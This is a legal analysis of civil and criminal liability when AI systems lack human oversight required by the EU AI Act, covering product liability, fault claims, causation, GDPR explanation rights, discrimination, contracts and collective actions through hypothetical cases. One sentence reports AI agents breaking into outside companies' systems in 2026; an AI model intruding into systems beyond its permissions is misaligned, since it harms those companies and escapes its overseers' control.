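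Germany's Bundestag passed its bill implementing the Product Liability Directive in October 2026, and the new rules apply from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). The final vote had been planned for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*). In January, Rossi and Morales (2026, *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive*) described the bill as an almost literal copy of the Directive's changes.

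Italy's government had a mandate from the legislature by January but no published draft. In June, Faegre Drinker reported that the process had begun and expected few changes to the Directive's text.

France and Spain were further behind. Neither had started the legislative process by the end of 2025, according to Rossi and Morales. Barreau de Paris' *Rapport sur le projet de transposition en droit français de la directive* (2026) examined a plan for the French law in March, but in June Faegre Drinker still counted both countries among the 13 without significant progress. Among smaller countries, Austria's government had not submitted a bill to parliament five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky.

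Victims can lose part of their protection if a country transposes the Directive late. An individual generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so a family in Spain would have to sue the software company under the old national rules. Judges must interpret those rules in line with the Directive as far as the wording allows. That may let them treat software as a product, but they would find it harder to apply a presumption that the national law does not contain. If the family loses because the country missed the deadline, the family may be able to claim damages from the state in a second lawsuit.

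## Damages claims based on fault

The Product Liability Directive leaves national rules on fault in place, and some victims can rely only on those rules. The ambulance service in the heart attack case is not a manufacturer, so the family can sue it only under national law. A company whose bakery burns down because the emergency system gave the fire too low a priority can't use the Directive either, since only individuals can claim under it. Both must prove that the defendant was at fault and that the fault caused their loss. National law determines whether a breach of Article 14 or Article 26 of the AI Act counts as fault, because the Act has no rule on this.

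### Two uses of a breach in German law

A claimant in Germany can use a breach of the AI Act under either paragraph of section 823 of the Civil Code. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *CM and DS v Volkswagen AG* (2025), a judgment on diesel cars, sets out both in English. Under paragraph 1, anyone who unlawfully harms another person's life, body, health, freedom, property or "other right", whether negligently or intentionally, must pay for the damage. Paragraph 2 imposes the same duty on anyone who infringes "a statute which is intended to protect another person", which German lawyers call a protective law.

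Under paragraph 1, the breach is only evidence of carelessness. The family would argue that a careful company would have given the dispatcher an override, and would cite Article 14(4)(d) to show what the law expected of developers. The company could reply that it had installed an equally effective safeguard, because the court judges its care as a whole. Complying with Article 14 would not automatically clear the company either, because German courts tend to treat safety rules as a minimum. Since a 1968 case about a contaminated chicken vaccine, they have also made manufacturers disprove fault once the claimant shows that a defective product caused the harm.

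Under paragraph 2, a claimant can rely on the breach without showing harm to one of the rights listed in paragraph 1, and can recover purely financial losses if the statute is meant to prevent them. Paragraph 1 does not cover such losses, and *KI-Haftungsfragen*, Wilmer's lecture slides on AI liability, notes this exclusion for producers. Paragraph 2 still requires fault, but the statute defines the duty, and a court will often expect a defendant who breached that duty to explain why the breach was not negligent. A person who has lost only money may have no claim without paragraph 2, but it would help the heart attack victim's family only a little because paragraph 1 already covers death.

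The family could use Article 26 in the same two ways against the ambulance service. They could argue that anyone at the dispatcher's desk could see there was no override. The service could point to the CE marking, but that would not explain why it ignored an obvious gap. Many German rescue services are part of the public administration, in which case a separate rule on official liability applies. Under that rule, the public body must pay damages if an official negligently breaches a duty owed to the injured person, so the family would have to show that Article 26 protects patients.

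### Whether Article 14 protects individuals

Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) restated the test for a protective law in *Schadensersatzanspruch gegen Fahrzeughersteller bei Kauf eines Fahrzeugs mit unzulässiger Abschalteinrichtung* (2023), another diesel judgment. The legislator must have wanted the rule to protect individuals or particular groups, though this need not have been the main aim. It is not enough that people happen to benefit when others obey the rule. A damages claim must also make sense within liability law as a whole. The claimant must belong to the protected group and have suffered the kind of harm the rule is meant to prevent.

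Article 14(2) helps a claimant with the first part of this test because it aims to protect the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. A patient whose call the system ranks clearly belongs to the protected group, and a death from a wrong priority code is the kind of harm the rule is meant to prevent. A claim for that death would also be consistent with existing law, because paragraph 1 already protects life against negligence.

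The software company would answer that the AI Act relies on public enforcement and contains no right to damages. The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022), a separate proposal to help victims, states in its preamble that safety requirements like those in the AI Act "do not provide individual relief". Since the Commission later withdrew that proposal, the company could argue that a court should not use national law to create what the EU failed to enact.

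This argument is weaker than it seems, because the preamble describes what the AI Act itself provides and does not rule out claims under national law. The proposal was in fact based on the assumption that breaching the Act's requirements could amount to fault in an ordinary damages claim, and Article 14 was among the requirements it listed. Still, a withdrawn proposal is weak evidence, for either side, of what Parliament and Council meant when they adopted the Act.

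Two judgments of the EU Court of Justice provide better guidance. The first concerned Elisabeth Schmitt, who received silicone breast implants in Germany in 2008. The French manufacturer, Poly Implant Prothèse, had used industrial silicone, and Schmitt sued TÜV Rheinland, the notified body that had checked the company's quality system. According to Brick Court Chambers, whose member David Anderson represented TÜV, the Court held in 2017 that the notified body is involved in order to protect the end users of medical devices. But it left the conditions for liability to national law, as long as national rules treat such claims no worse than similar domestic ones and do not make them practically impossible. Palmer and Campbell (2017), in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, describe this as sending the question of direct liability back to the national courts.

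Schmitt's claim failed in Germany because she could not show that TÜV had broken its duties. But in 2020, in a case a health insurer brought over the same implants, the Bundesgerichtshof accepted that the rules on notified bodies are protective laws. This helps the heart attack victim's family, because if a notified body's duties protect patients, the manufacturer's own duty to build a controllable system presumably does too.

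The second judgment went further. A buyer, QB, had bought a Mercedes with software that reduced exhaust gas recirculation in cold weather, which increased emissions. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Mercedes-Benz Group (Liability of manufacturers of vehicles fitted with defeat devices)* (2023), a press release on the case, explains that the rules on vehicle approval protect the individual buyer as well as the public. Member states must therefore give the buyer a right to compensation if an unlawful defeat device caused the buyer damage. The Court's main reason was that the manufacturer must give the buyer a certificate of conformity, which the buyer needs to put the car on the road. The Court saw this as a direct link between manufacturer and buyer.

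The AI Act has no equivalent link between the provider and the patient. The provider signs a declaration of conformity but keeps it for the authorities. The ambulance service is closer to QB's position because it sees the CE marking when it buys the system. If it paid €2 million for a system it cannot lawfully use, it could argue that the provider owes it part of the price. But Article 14 is meant to protect people from harm, and nothing in it suggests that it also protects the value of the purchase. The patient is clearly among the people Article 14 is meant to protect, but the provider never certified anything to him.

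Later German rulings show that a protective law may protect only some interests. The Bundesgerichtshof awarded car buyers the loss in value caused by the unlawful device, but held that negligence alone did not entitle them to return the car for a refund. Trial courts must set the amount between 5% and 15% of the purchase price. One claimant, DS, had paid €32,000, so his range would be €1,600 to €4,800. A Bavarian court refused to follow this model because it thought the model contradicted the main purpose of the emissions rules (Gesetze Bayern, 2023). In *CM and DS*, the EU Court accepted the range in principle, if it leads to adequate compensation. The Bundesgerichtshof (2026) was still applying its 2023 ruling in April.

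Article 14 is probably a protective law where a person is killed or injured. It is much less certain that EU law obliges every member state to treat it as one, because *Schmitt* left that choice to national law and the reasoning in the Mercedes case depends on a document that patients never receive. Article 26(5), which requires a deployer to suspend a system that may endanger health, has as clear a protective purpose as Article 14. A missing log rarely harms anyone, so the deployer's duty to keep logs is a weaker basis for a claim.

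A provider could deny fault by arguing that it had misread Article 14 in good faith. In the diesel cases, the manufacturer had to show that its legal error was unavoidable even after a rigorous examination of the law. The EU Court held in *CM and DS* that neither official approval of the car nor proof that the authority would have approved the device if asked could excuse the manufacturer. A provider that assessed its own system doesn't even have an official approval to rely on. The argument cannot succeed if the system lacks an override, but a provider that took legal advice and concluded that Article 14 allows inscrutable models might have a better chance. Even so, German courts usually expect a company to bear the risk when it relies on the more convenient reading of unsettled law.

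### France and the Netherlands

Under French law, it largely does not matter whether Article 14 protects individuals. Articles 1240 and 1241 of the French Civil Code require anyone whose fault or negligence causes damage to compensate for it. They do not list protected rights, and breaking a legal duty is normally a fault in itself. The family would only have to prove the breach, the damage and the causal link. In the implant affair, the Paris Court of Appeal held TÜV Rheinland liable to women in 2021 for ordinary negligence.

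France restricts fault claims against manufacturers because its product liability rules take priority. The victim must show a fault beyond the product's lack of safety, such as continuing to sell it after learning of the danger. A provider that ignored repeated reports from dispatchers who could not correct the codes would fit that description. If the ambulance service were public, the family would have to sue it in the administrative courts.

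Dutch law falls between French and German law. Breaching a statutory duty is unlawful under Article 6:162 of the Dutch Civil Code, much as in France. But Article 6:163 excludes compensation if the rule does not protect against the damage the claimant suffered, so a Dutch court would ask whether Article 14 of the AI Act protects against that damage, similarly to a German court. The Dutch court would treat this as a limit on the claim, however, and would not first need to find that Article 14 belongs to a special class of protective laws.

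### Whether oversight would have prevented the harm

Even a clear breach leads to no damages if the harm would have happened anyway. If the system lacked an override, the court has to imagine what the overseer would have done with a working one, and each step of that reasoning adds uncertainty.

Suppose experts agree on three figures for the calls that the emergency system gets wrong. A dispatcher with an override would notice the error with a probability of 0.6. Having noticed it, they would act with a probability of 0.9, and acting would save the patient with a probability of 0.8. The chance that the override would have prevented the death is the product of the three:

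0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.432

In about 57% of cases, then, the patient would have died even with a lawful design. Under a more-likely-than-not standard, which Irish courts use, for example, the family loses. But each of the three steps is more likely than not when taken alone, so a judge who considered them one at a time could find all three proven and award full damages, even though the three would probably not all have happened.

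Evidence about the particular case can change the result. In the heart attack case, the dispatcher suspected the error, so the first probability is 1 and the chance of preventing the death rises to 72%. If the court also believes the dispatcher's testimony that they would have raised the priority, only the medical question remains, and the chance is 80%. Average figures matter most when nobody noticed anything, which is typical of opaque designs. A claimant in that position should rely on every breach of Article 14 together. If a lawful system would also have displayed a warning about uncertain codes, and the warning would have raised the chance of noticing the error to 0.85, the chance of preventing the death becomes 61%.

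German courts ordinarily require more than a balance of probabilities. The judge must be convinced beyond reasonable doubt, though not beyond all doubt, so a 72% probability would probably not be enough. But the courts sometimes reverse the burden of proof after a gross breach of duties that protect life and health. The Bundesgerichtshof did this in 2017 in a case against a home emergency call service. A customer had pressed his alarm, and the operator heard him groaning but did not call an ambulance. A family suing over AI dispatch could rely on that case, particularly against whoever runs the service. It is less clear whether courts would extend the reversal to the company that wrote the software.

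French courts often avoid the all-or-nothing result by compensating for the lost chance itself. The table applies these rules to the hypothetical damages of €600,000.

| Rule on causation | Override would have helped in 43% of cases | In 72% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, family must convince the judge | Nothing | Probably nothing |
| Germany, burden reversed after a gross breach | €600,000 | €600,000 |
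| More likely than not, as in Ireland | Nothing | €600,000 |
| France, loss of a chance | €259,200 | €432,000 |

Dutch courts presume causation if a rule guards against a specific danger and that danger has materialised. The defendant can rebut this by making it plausible that the harm would have occurred anyway, so an agreed figure of 43% would probably defeat the presumption. In exceptional cases Dutch courts award a share of the damages, as they did in 2006 for a worker whose lung cancer could have come from asbestos or smoking.

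These claims are harder to win because people are generally poor at overseeing AI systems. The company can cite the experiments in which people accepted many wrong outputs, and argue that giving the overseer an override would have changed little. The family should then ask for the company's risk assessment. If the company relied on overseers catching 90% of errors when it put the system on the market, it will find it hard to argue in court that they would have missed most of them.

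### The AI Liability Directive of 2022

The Commission's proposal of 28 September 2022 was meant to ease these problems of proof. It covered only claims based on fault and would have left national courts to decide what fault is, which losses count and how certain the judge must be. Countries could have kept rules more favourable to victims.

The proposal would have let a court order the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence even before the victim sued, if the victim had a plausible claim and had already asked for the evidence without success. During a lawsuit, the court could also have ordered a company that was not a defendant to disclose evidence. If a defendant ignored an order, the court would have presumed the breach of duty that the evidence was meant to prove.

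The other part was a presumption of causation in Article 4. It would have applied if three conditions were met:

1. The defendant was at fault because it breached a duty directly intended to prevent the damage that occurred.
2. The fault had, with reasonable likelihood, influenced the system's output or its failure to produce one.
3. The claimant proved that this output, or the lack of it, led to the damage.

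For claims against providers of high-risk systems, Article 4(2) limited the presumption's first condition to five kinds of breach. Point (c), which cited Article 14 of the AI Act, covered a system that the provider did not design to allow "effective oversight by natural persons". For deployers, then called users, the breaches in Article 4(3) included failing to follow the instructions or to suspend use when necessary. A defendant could have rebutted the presumption, or avoided it by showing that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove causation.

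The presumption might have spared the family from proving that the dispatcher would have noticed the error and acted on it. The family would still have had to prove the medical link, but its invented probability of 80% would have met a more-likely-than-not standard.

The second condition, however, is hard to apply to oversight failures. A missing override does not influence the system's output, because the system would have chosen code 4 either way. An override matters only afterwards, when someone wants to correct the code. The family could have argued that the relevant failure was that the system did not issue a corrected dispatch order. A court would have had good reason to accept this, since point (c) would otherwise have had little effect, but the company would have contested it.

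The proposal also excluded many systems with a person in the loop. Recital 15 left out damage caused by a human decision if the AI had only supplied information or advice, on the theory that such cases are no harder to prove than those without AI. A rejected applicant could not have used the presumption if the recruiter had made the decision after considering the CV sorter's ranking. The theory is doubtful for opaque systems, because a recruiter who followed a ranking they could not interpret may be unable to explain the rejection.

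### The withdrawal, and the dispute over a revival

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, and its work programme gave the reason as "No foreseeable agreement" (IAPP, *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*). The announcement came just after the US vice-president, JD Vance, criticised the EU's approach to regulating AI at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) accepts that American pressure may have played a part, but says the proposal's prospects were already poor before the summit.

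Parliament was also divided. Axel Voss, the German conservative who was steering the proposal through Parliament, called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake" (Kroet, 2025). Stieffatre's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* quotes him as arguing that companies already face 27 different liability laws, which a directive could bring closer together. But Parliament's internal market committee considered the proposal premature and unnecessary, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page. The Commission formally withdrew it in October 2025. That December, Parliament's legal affairs committee voted against challenging the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

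The dispute returned after AI agents broke into outside companies' systems in the summer of 2026. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) describes a plenary debate on 22 October in which Socialists and Greens attacked the withdrawal. In an interview shortly before the debate, Brando Benifei, a Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, argued that fines punish companies without compensating anyone, and that victims still struggle to prove fault and causation when a system acts autonomously. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes at home, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that van Sparrentak wants a liability act to cover the testing and development of AI as well.

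On the other side, Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative who helped lead Parliament's work on the Omnibus, said that the AI Act already gives the EU a full set of rules and that European developers are falling behind American and Chinese ones. Commissioner Jozef Síkela told Parliament that the Commission had supported the directive but that national governments were very reluctant. He said that the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive cover some aspects of liability. According to Jahangir, Henna Virkkunen had also defended the AI Act at a summit in Dublin earlier that month as sufficient for the risks from autonomous agents.

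Síkela's answer is fair for people injured by a defective product. Software manufacturers will now be liable in much the same way as the maker of a charger, so van Sparrentak's example is a poor one. But Síkela's answer does not help the bakery, or a family whose best claim is against the organisation that used the system. Kokalari is right that nobody has seen the high-risk rules in operation yet, but even when they apply in full, they will not compensate anyone. Benifei is therefore right that there is a gap. Reviving the 2022 text would only partly close it, because that text would not have made AI companies liable without fault, as the charger comparison implies it would. A July 2025 study that Parliament published did recommend strict liability for high-risk AI, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems*.

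Any new directive would also come late. The 2022 proposal gave member states two years to write it into national law and covered only damage that occurred after that. On the same schedule, a directive adopted at the end of 2027 would cover only damage that occurred after the end of 2029, two years after Article 14 starts to apply to systems like the CV sorter.

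## Claims for lost jobs, refused credit and other harm without injury

Many high-risk systems help decide who gets a job, a loan or a benefit, and people harmed by a wrong decision usually lose money or an opportunity, not their health. The Product Liability Directive does not cover such losses on their own, and fault-based claims for purely financial loss are difficult in countries like Germany. Victims therefore rely mainly on data protection and discrimination law, while the companies involved can bring contract claims against each other. These laws apply regardless of when a system first went on sale, so they also protect people whom Article 14 does not yet cover.

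### When a decision counts as solely automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Refusing someone a loan or a job will usually qualify. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A company relying on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

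The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU Court of Justice's judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. The agency told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that the lenders made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision, because lenders drew strongly on it and a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. Had the Court ruled otherwise, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ an explanation, and the lender could not have given one because it did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

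Boardman notes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duties under Article 22 therefore apply to the credit agency as well as the lender. They will apply less often to the maker of a hiring tool. SCHUFA calculated and sold scores on its own account, whereas a software company that runs a retailer's CV sorter normally processes the applicants' data on the retailer's behalf. In that case, the retailer must comply.

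Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling rests on a factual finding about how strongly lenders relied on the score. The ruling therefore probably wouldn't cover a retailer whose recruiters overrode the tool as often as the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did, even though those professionals' oversight did not stop the AI's discrimination.

An overseer who cannot override the system does not make its decision any less automated. A recruiter whose name appears on a rejection letter has played no part in the decision if the software prevents them from changing it. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 require meaningful review by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The contract and consent exceptions do not solve the problem, because they also require human intervention. A missing override can therefore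 breach the GDPR as well as Article 14 of the AI Act. If the system is opaque, the recruiter may be able to override it but have no basis for doing so. If they accept nearly every score for that reason, the SCHUFA ruling probably applies.

A decision can have good oversight under Article 14 and still fall under Article 22. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) note that lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a human in the loop, without whom the process produces no decision. They see Article 14 as requiring someone who can correct a process that otherwise runs by itself. Suppose the CV sorter sends each rejection after two days unless a recruiter stops it. The recruiter may be able to oversee the tool effectively, but a rejection that nobody looked at is still solely automated. Requiring a click for each rejection would make the recruiter part of the decision, though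 Baum and Laux add that this means little if the person lacks the necessary capacity, information and authority.

Article 22 may change. In a separate proposal on data law, the Commission wanted to let companies treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. According to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, the Council's first compromise text appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026, and Parliament is expected to settle its own in February 2027. The current wording applies until the two agree on a new one.

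### The explanation a rejected person can demand

People subject to a solely automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15 of the GDPR. The Court explained what this means in the case of CK, an Austrian woman. A mobile phone company had refused her a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested that her credit was very good.

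The explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to the CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can tell which of their data it used and how. Handing over a complex formula or listing every step is not enough, and the system's complexity does not excuse the company from explaining. It may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

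That last option helps companies with opaque models. The retailer could rerun an application with one more year of management experience and report the new score without knowing how the model works. But a few reruns may miss the factor that mattered, and an explanation that leaves it out does not describe what the tool did.

A company that relies on trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets. Secrecy can therefore delay an explanation or limit its detail, but it does not justify refusing one.

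Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people affected by decisions in which a human played a real part. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a deployer that makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of an Annex III system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so the GDPR normally covers a solely automated job rejection, while Article 86 covers one that a recruiter genuinely considered.

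*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that these explanations must allow people to challenge decisions effectively. The retailer can say that the score determined who got an interview, but if nobody knows what produced the score, it can hardly explain the main elements of the decision. It should therefore make sure that its contract with the software company entitles it to the information it needs.

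Article 86 does not provide for compensation, and Article 99(4) does not list breaches of it, so any fine depends on national law. Its starting date is also uncertain, because the Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk but not Article 86 itself. A rejected applicant probably can't rely on Article 86 before December 2027, or against the deployer of an older system that the Act still exempts.

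### Compensation under the GDPR

Article 82 of the GDPR gives people compensation for financial loss and for non-material harm such as distress. In a 2023 case against the Austrian postal service, the Court held that claimants must prove that a breach of the GDPR caused them damage, though the damage need not reach any minimum level of seriousness. The Court presumes that the company was at fault unless the company proves otherwise, which is a considerable advantage that claimants lack in ordinary fault-based claims.

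In 2025 the Court accepted that negative feelings such as annoyance can count as damage if the claimant proves that they had those feelings and that the breach caused them. In that case, a bank had mistakenly revealed a job applicant's salary negotiations to a third party. Awards for such harm tend to be small. In 2024 the Bundesgerichtshof suggested about €100 for people who had merely lost control of their Facebook data.

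The larger loss is usually the job or the loan, and there the main obstacle is again causation.

### Discrimination and the burden of proof

EU law prohibits discrimination based on sex or racial or ethnic origin in both employment and services. For religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, the EU rules cover only employment, though many countries go further. A claimant must establish facts from which a court can presume discrimination. The defendant must then prove that there was none.

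The Court developed this approach in cases about pay. *Handels- og Kontorfunktionaerernes Forbund i Danmark v Dansk Arbejdsgiverforening for Danfoss*, a summary by the Czech government office Úřad vlády ČR, describes a 1989 ruling on the Danish company Danfoss, which paid individual supplements based on criteria including mobility, training and seniority. A union showed that in the wage groups of two women, men earned more on average, but no individual woman could find out why she earned less than a man doing the same work. The Court held that if a pay system totally lacks transparency, and women in a relatively large group earn less on average, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. Requiring more proof from the women would have left them without effective legal protection.

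This reasoning also applies to an opaque hiring tool. In *Danfoss* the Court relied on an earlier case in which it had condemned a recruitment system because its lack of transparency prevented courts from supervising it. A score that nobody can explain creates the same problem. But the women's case in *Danfoss* also depended on figures showing that women did worse, and a rejected applicant rarely knows how the CV sorter treated anyone else.

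The Court considered that difficulty in 2012, in the case of Galina Meister, a software developer who had applied twice to a German company and been rejected without an interview or reasons. The Court held that she had no right to learn whether the company had hired someone else, but that its refusal to disclose any information could help establish a presumption of discrimination. A retailer that refuses to disclose anything about its tool takes a similar risk.

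The figures must also compare applicants with similar qualifications, because they, unlike employees doing the same work, are not already comparable. In *Specialarbejderforbundet i Danmark v Dansk Industri* (1995), a case about piecework pay, the Court required "significant statistics" before the employer had to justify a difference. Results from a single vacancy with 20 interview places would prove little. A year's results showing that the CV sorter proposed 6% of men and only 3% of equally qualified women would be much stronger evidence.

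According to Lexnet's *Jurisprudence of the European Union*, the burden of proof in the later *Cadman* case, on pay based on seniority, did not shift to the employer unless the worker could give evidence that discrimination was likely. By analogy, a retailer whose tool openly rewards experience has a better defence than one that cannot say what its tool rewards.

*Danfoss* therefore probably applies to an opaque hiring tool if the applicant has meaningful comparative figures, but opacity alone should not shift the burden of proof. Once the burden has shifted, the retailer will struggle to meet it. It could rerun the applications without any sign of maternity leave and show that the scores stay the same, which would rule out one explanation for the difference, but the model may still be using another characteristic linked to sex. The retailer can also justify a neutral criterion that disadvantages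 women if it is necessary for a legitimate aim, but the retailer has to know what the criterion is.

Compensation must be effective and deter further discrimination. German law limits compensation for non-material harm to three months' salary if the applicant would not have got the job even without discrimination. Applicants in Germany normally have only two months to claim in writing.

### The deployer's claim against the provider

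Suppose a market surveillance authority has the CV sorter withdrawn because recruiters cannot interpret its scores. The retailer pays €90,000 a year for the tool and now has to screen applications by hand. Its claim against the software company depends on the contract and national law. The tool's opacity helps the retailer, which only has to show that the missing explanation makes the tool unfit for the agreed use, without showing why any applicant got a particular score.

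The claim is simplest if the contract promises compliance with Article 14. Without such a promise, the retailer can argue that a hiring tool it cannot lawfully use for hiring is defective. In a 2019 diesel case, the Bundesgerichtshof took a similar view of cars that risked being banned from the road because of their unlawful software. The argument fails for an older tool that the AI Act exempts, because the retailer may still use it. German law also generally bars warranty claims by a buyer who knew of the defect when signing. This could rule out a claim by a retailer that saw during a trial that the tool had no override.

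Remedies can include repair, a lower price, termination and damages, but software contracts often cap the damages. If the retailer loses €400,000 and the cap is one year's fees of €90,000, it recovers only €90,000. National law limits these caps. German law does not allow a company to exclude liability for its own intentional breaches in advance, and German courts restrict standard terms that cap liability for gross negligence or breach of essential duties. In France, a clause has no effect if it deprives an essential obligation of its substance. A provider that knew its stop button did not work probably could not rely on the cap in either country. The cap does not bind rejected applicants, because they did not sign the contract.

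### Collective actions

Directive (EU) 2020/1828 lets approved organisations, such as consumer associations, sue businesses on behalf of consumers. It covers breaches of listed EU laws, including the GDPR and the AI Act. An organisation can ask a court to stop an unlawful practice without proving that anyone lost money or that the business was at fault. It can claim compensation only if another law gives consumers a right to it, as the GDPR does but the AI Act does not.

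Job applicants are not usually consumers, but under Article 80 of the GDPR they can authorise a non-profit organisation active in data protection to act for them. The organisation can also claim compensation on their behalf if national law allows it. In some countries consumers must opt in to an action for compensation, while in others they are included unless they opt out. Consumers who live outside the country where the action is brought must always opt in.

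Collective actions suit opaque systems because a pattern may appear only across hundreds of decisions. The organisation bringing the action can also ask the court to order the business to disclose evidence. Proving what each person lost remains difficult.

### A refused loan of €20,000

In February 2028 a woman applies to a bank for a loan of €20,000 over five years at 7% interest. The bank uses credit-scoring software that another company began selling a month earlier. She scores 480, and the cut-off is 500. The loan officer sees only the score and cannot approve anyone below the cut-off, so the bank refuses. She borrows from another lender at 11%, which raises her monthly payment from about €396 to €435 and costs her about €2,330 more over the five years. She suspects that a year of parental leave lowered her score, but nobody at the bank can tell her whether it did.

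| Claim | What the claimant must prove | What the claimant can get |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant asks the bank for an explanation | Automated processing led to the refusal | Reasons and a review, perhaps the loan |
| Applicant claims GDPR damages from the bank | A breach, her loss and the causal link | The €2,330 if a lawful review would have led to approval, and compensation for distress |
| Applicant sues the bank for sex discrimination | Facts that suggest discrimination | The €2,330, though only once, and any further compensation under national law |
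| Bank sues the software company | The product does not conform to the contract, and the bank's loss | A refund or lower price, and damages up to any valid cap |
| Consumer organisation sues the bank | A breach, and a right to compensation if it claims money | An order to stop, and compensation for the group |

An applicant who is refused a loan should first ask for an explanation, which costs little and may still get her the loan. She can rely on the GDPR and on the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which EU countries had to apply from 20 November 2026. The directive entitles consumers to human intervention, an explanation and a review when a credit assessment involves automated processing. Article 86 of the AI Act therefore adds little in her case.

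In the GDPR claim, the bank will say that it needed an automated decision to enter into the contract. Even if a court agrees, the bank had to offer human intervention by someone able to change the result. If it did not, the breach is clear. The applicant will find it harder to prove that a proper review would have led to approval, because the score is opaque and she can't point to a mistake in it. Evidence that the bank approved similar applicants would help.

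The discrimination claim is more promising if she can get figures. Suppose a consumer organisation finds that, among applicants with similar incomes and debts, the bank refused 150 of 1,000 men and 240 of 1,000 women. That difference, together with a score nobody can explain, should be enough to shift the burden of proof to the bank. The bank would then have to show that the difference has nothing to do with sex, or that its cause is necessary for predicting repayment.

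She has no contract with the software company, so a claim against it would depend on national fault rules and on whether Article 14 protects purely financial interests.

If the bank had refused women at the same rate as men, it would have refused 150 of them, so the difference accounts for 90 refusals. But nobody can tell which 90 of the 240 women would have got a loan. Assuming each of the 240 lost €2,330, a court could reach three very different results:

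- If each woman must prove that she would have got the loan, they may all receive nothing.
- If the court compensates for a lost chance, each receives 90/240 of her loss, or about €874, and the bank pays €209,700 in total.
- If the bank must prove which women it would have refused anyway, and cannot, it pays all 240 in full, or €559,200.

The bank can try to recover this money from the software company. If a valid cap limits damages to one year's fees of €120,000, the bank bears €89,700 of the loss in the second case and €439,200 in the third.

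## Criminal liability

Breaching Article 14 is not a crime under EU law, because the AI Act provides only for administrative fines. But if someone dies or is hurt, a national prosecutor can charge the people responsible with negligent homicide or negligent injury, and use the breach to show that they were careless. Italy has also made it an offence to leave out human oversight measures when this puts people in danger.

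A criminal case is harder to win than a civil one. The prosecution must prove every part of the offence beyond reasonable doubt, without the presumptions that help victims under the Product Liability Directive. Criminal cases will also rarely concern a refused job or loan, because carelessly causing someone a purely financial loss is generally not a crime. France punishes intentional discrimination in hiring, but a retailer lacks that intent if it does not know that its CV sorter marks women down.

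A heavy fine under the Act may also rule out a later criminal penalty. EU law forbids punishing anyone twice for the same facts, and the Court of Justice held in 2023 that this rule can cover administrative fines if they are severe enough. In that case, Italy's competition authority had fined Volkswagen €5 million and German prosecutors had fined it €1 billion over the same emissions software. The rule protects only the fined company, so a prosecutor could still charge its managers.

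### Negligent homicide, element by element

Under German law, negligent homicide carries up to five years in prison and negligent injury up to three. For each offence, the court looks separately for a breach of duty, foreseeable harm, causation, avoidability and personal fault.

Judges decide whether someone breached a duty of care by asking what a careful person in the same position would have done, and they often look to statutes and technical standards for the answer. In the heart attack case, they could find that answer in Article 14(4)(d). As in a civil claim, the missing override would be strong but not conclusive evidence of carelessness. Because the Act places its duties on the company, the court would also have to establish which person there was in charge of meeting them.

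The defendant must have been able to foresee the main features of the harm, but not every detail of how it came about. It was enough that people at the software company could foresee that a wrong code might delay an ambulance and that nobody could correct it, even if they did not know that the model misreads jaw pain. The company's own risk assessment under Article 9 may prove that the harm was foreseeable.

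Causation is fairly simple here. The system gave the call code 4, and the ambulance came too late. Several careless people can each cause the same death, so the company's managers could not avoid liability by blaming the ambulance service for buying the product.

Avoidability is often the hardest element to prove. In 1957 the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's top criminal court, considered the case of a lorry driver who had overtaken a cyclist too closely and killed him. The cyclist was so drunk that he might have swerved under the lorry even if the driver had kept a safe distance, so the driver could not be convicted of killing him. If a prompt ambulance would have had an 80% chance of saving the heart attack patient, the same reasoning could lead to an acquittal, however obvious the breach of Article 14.

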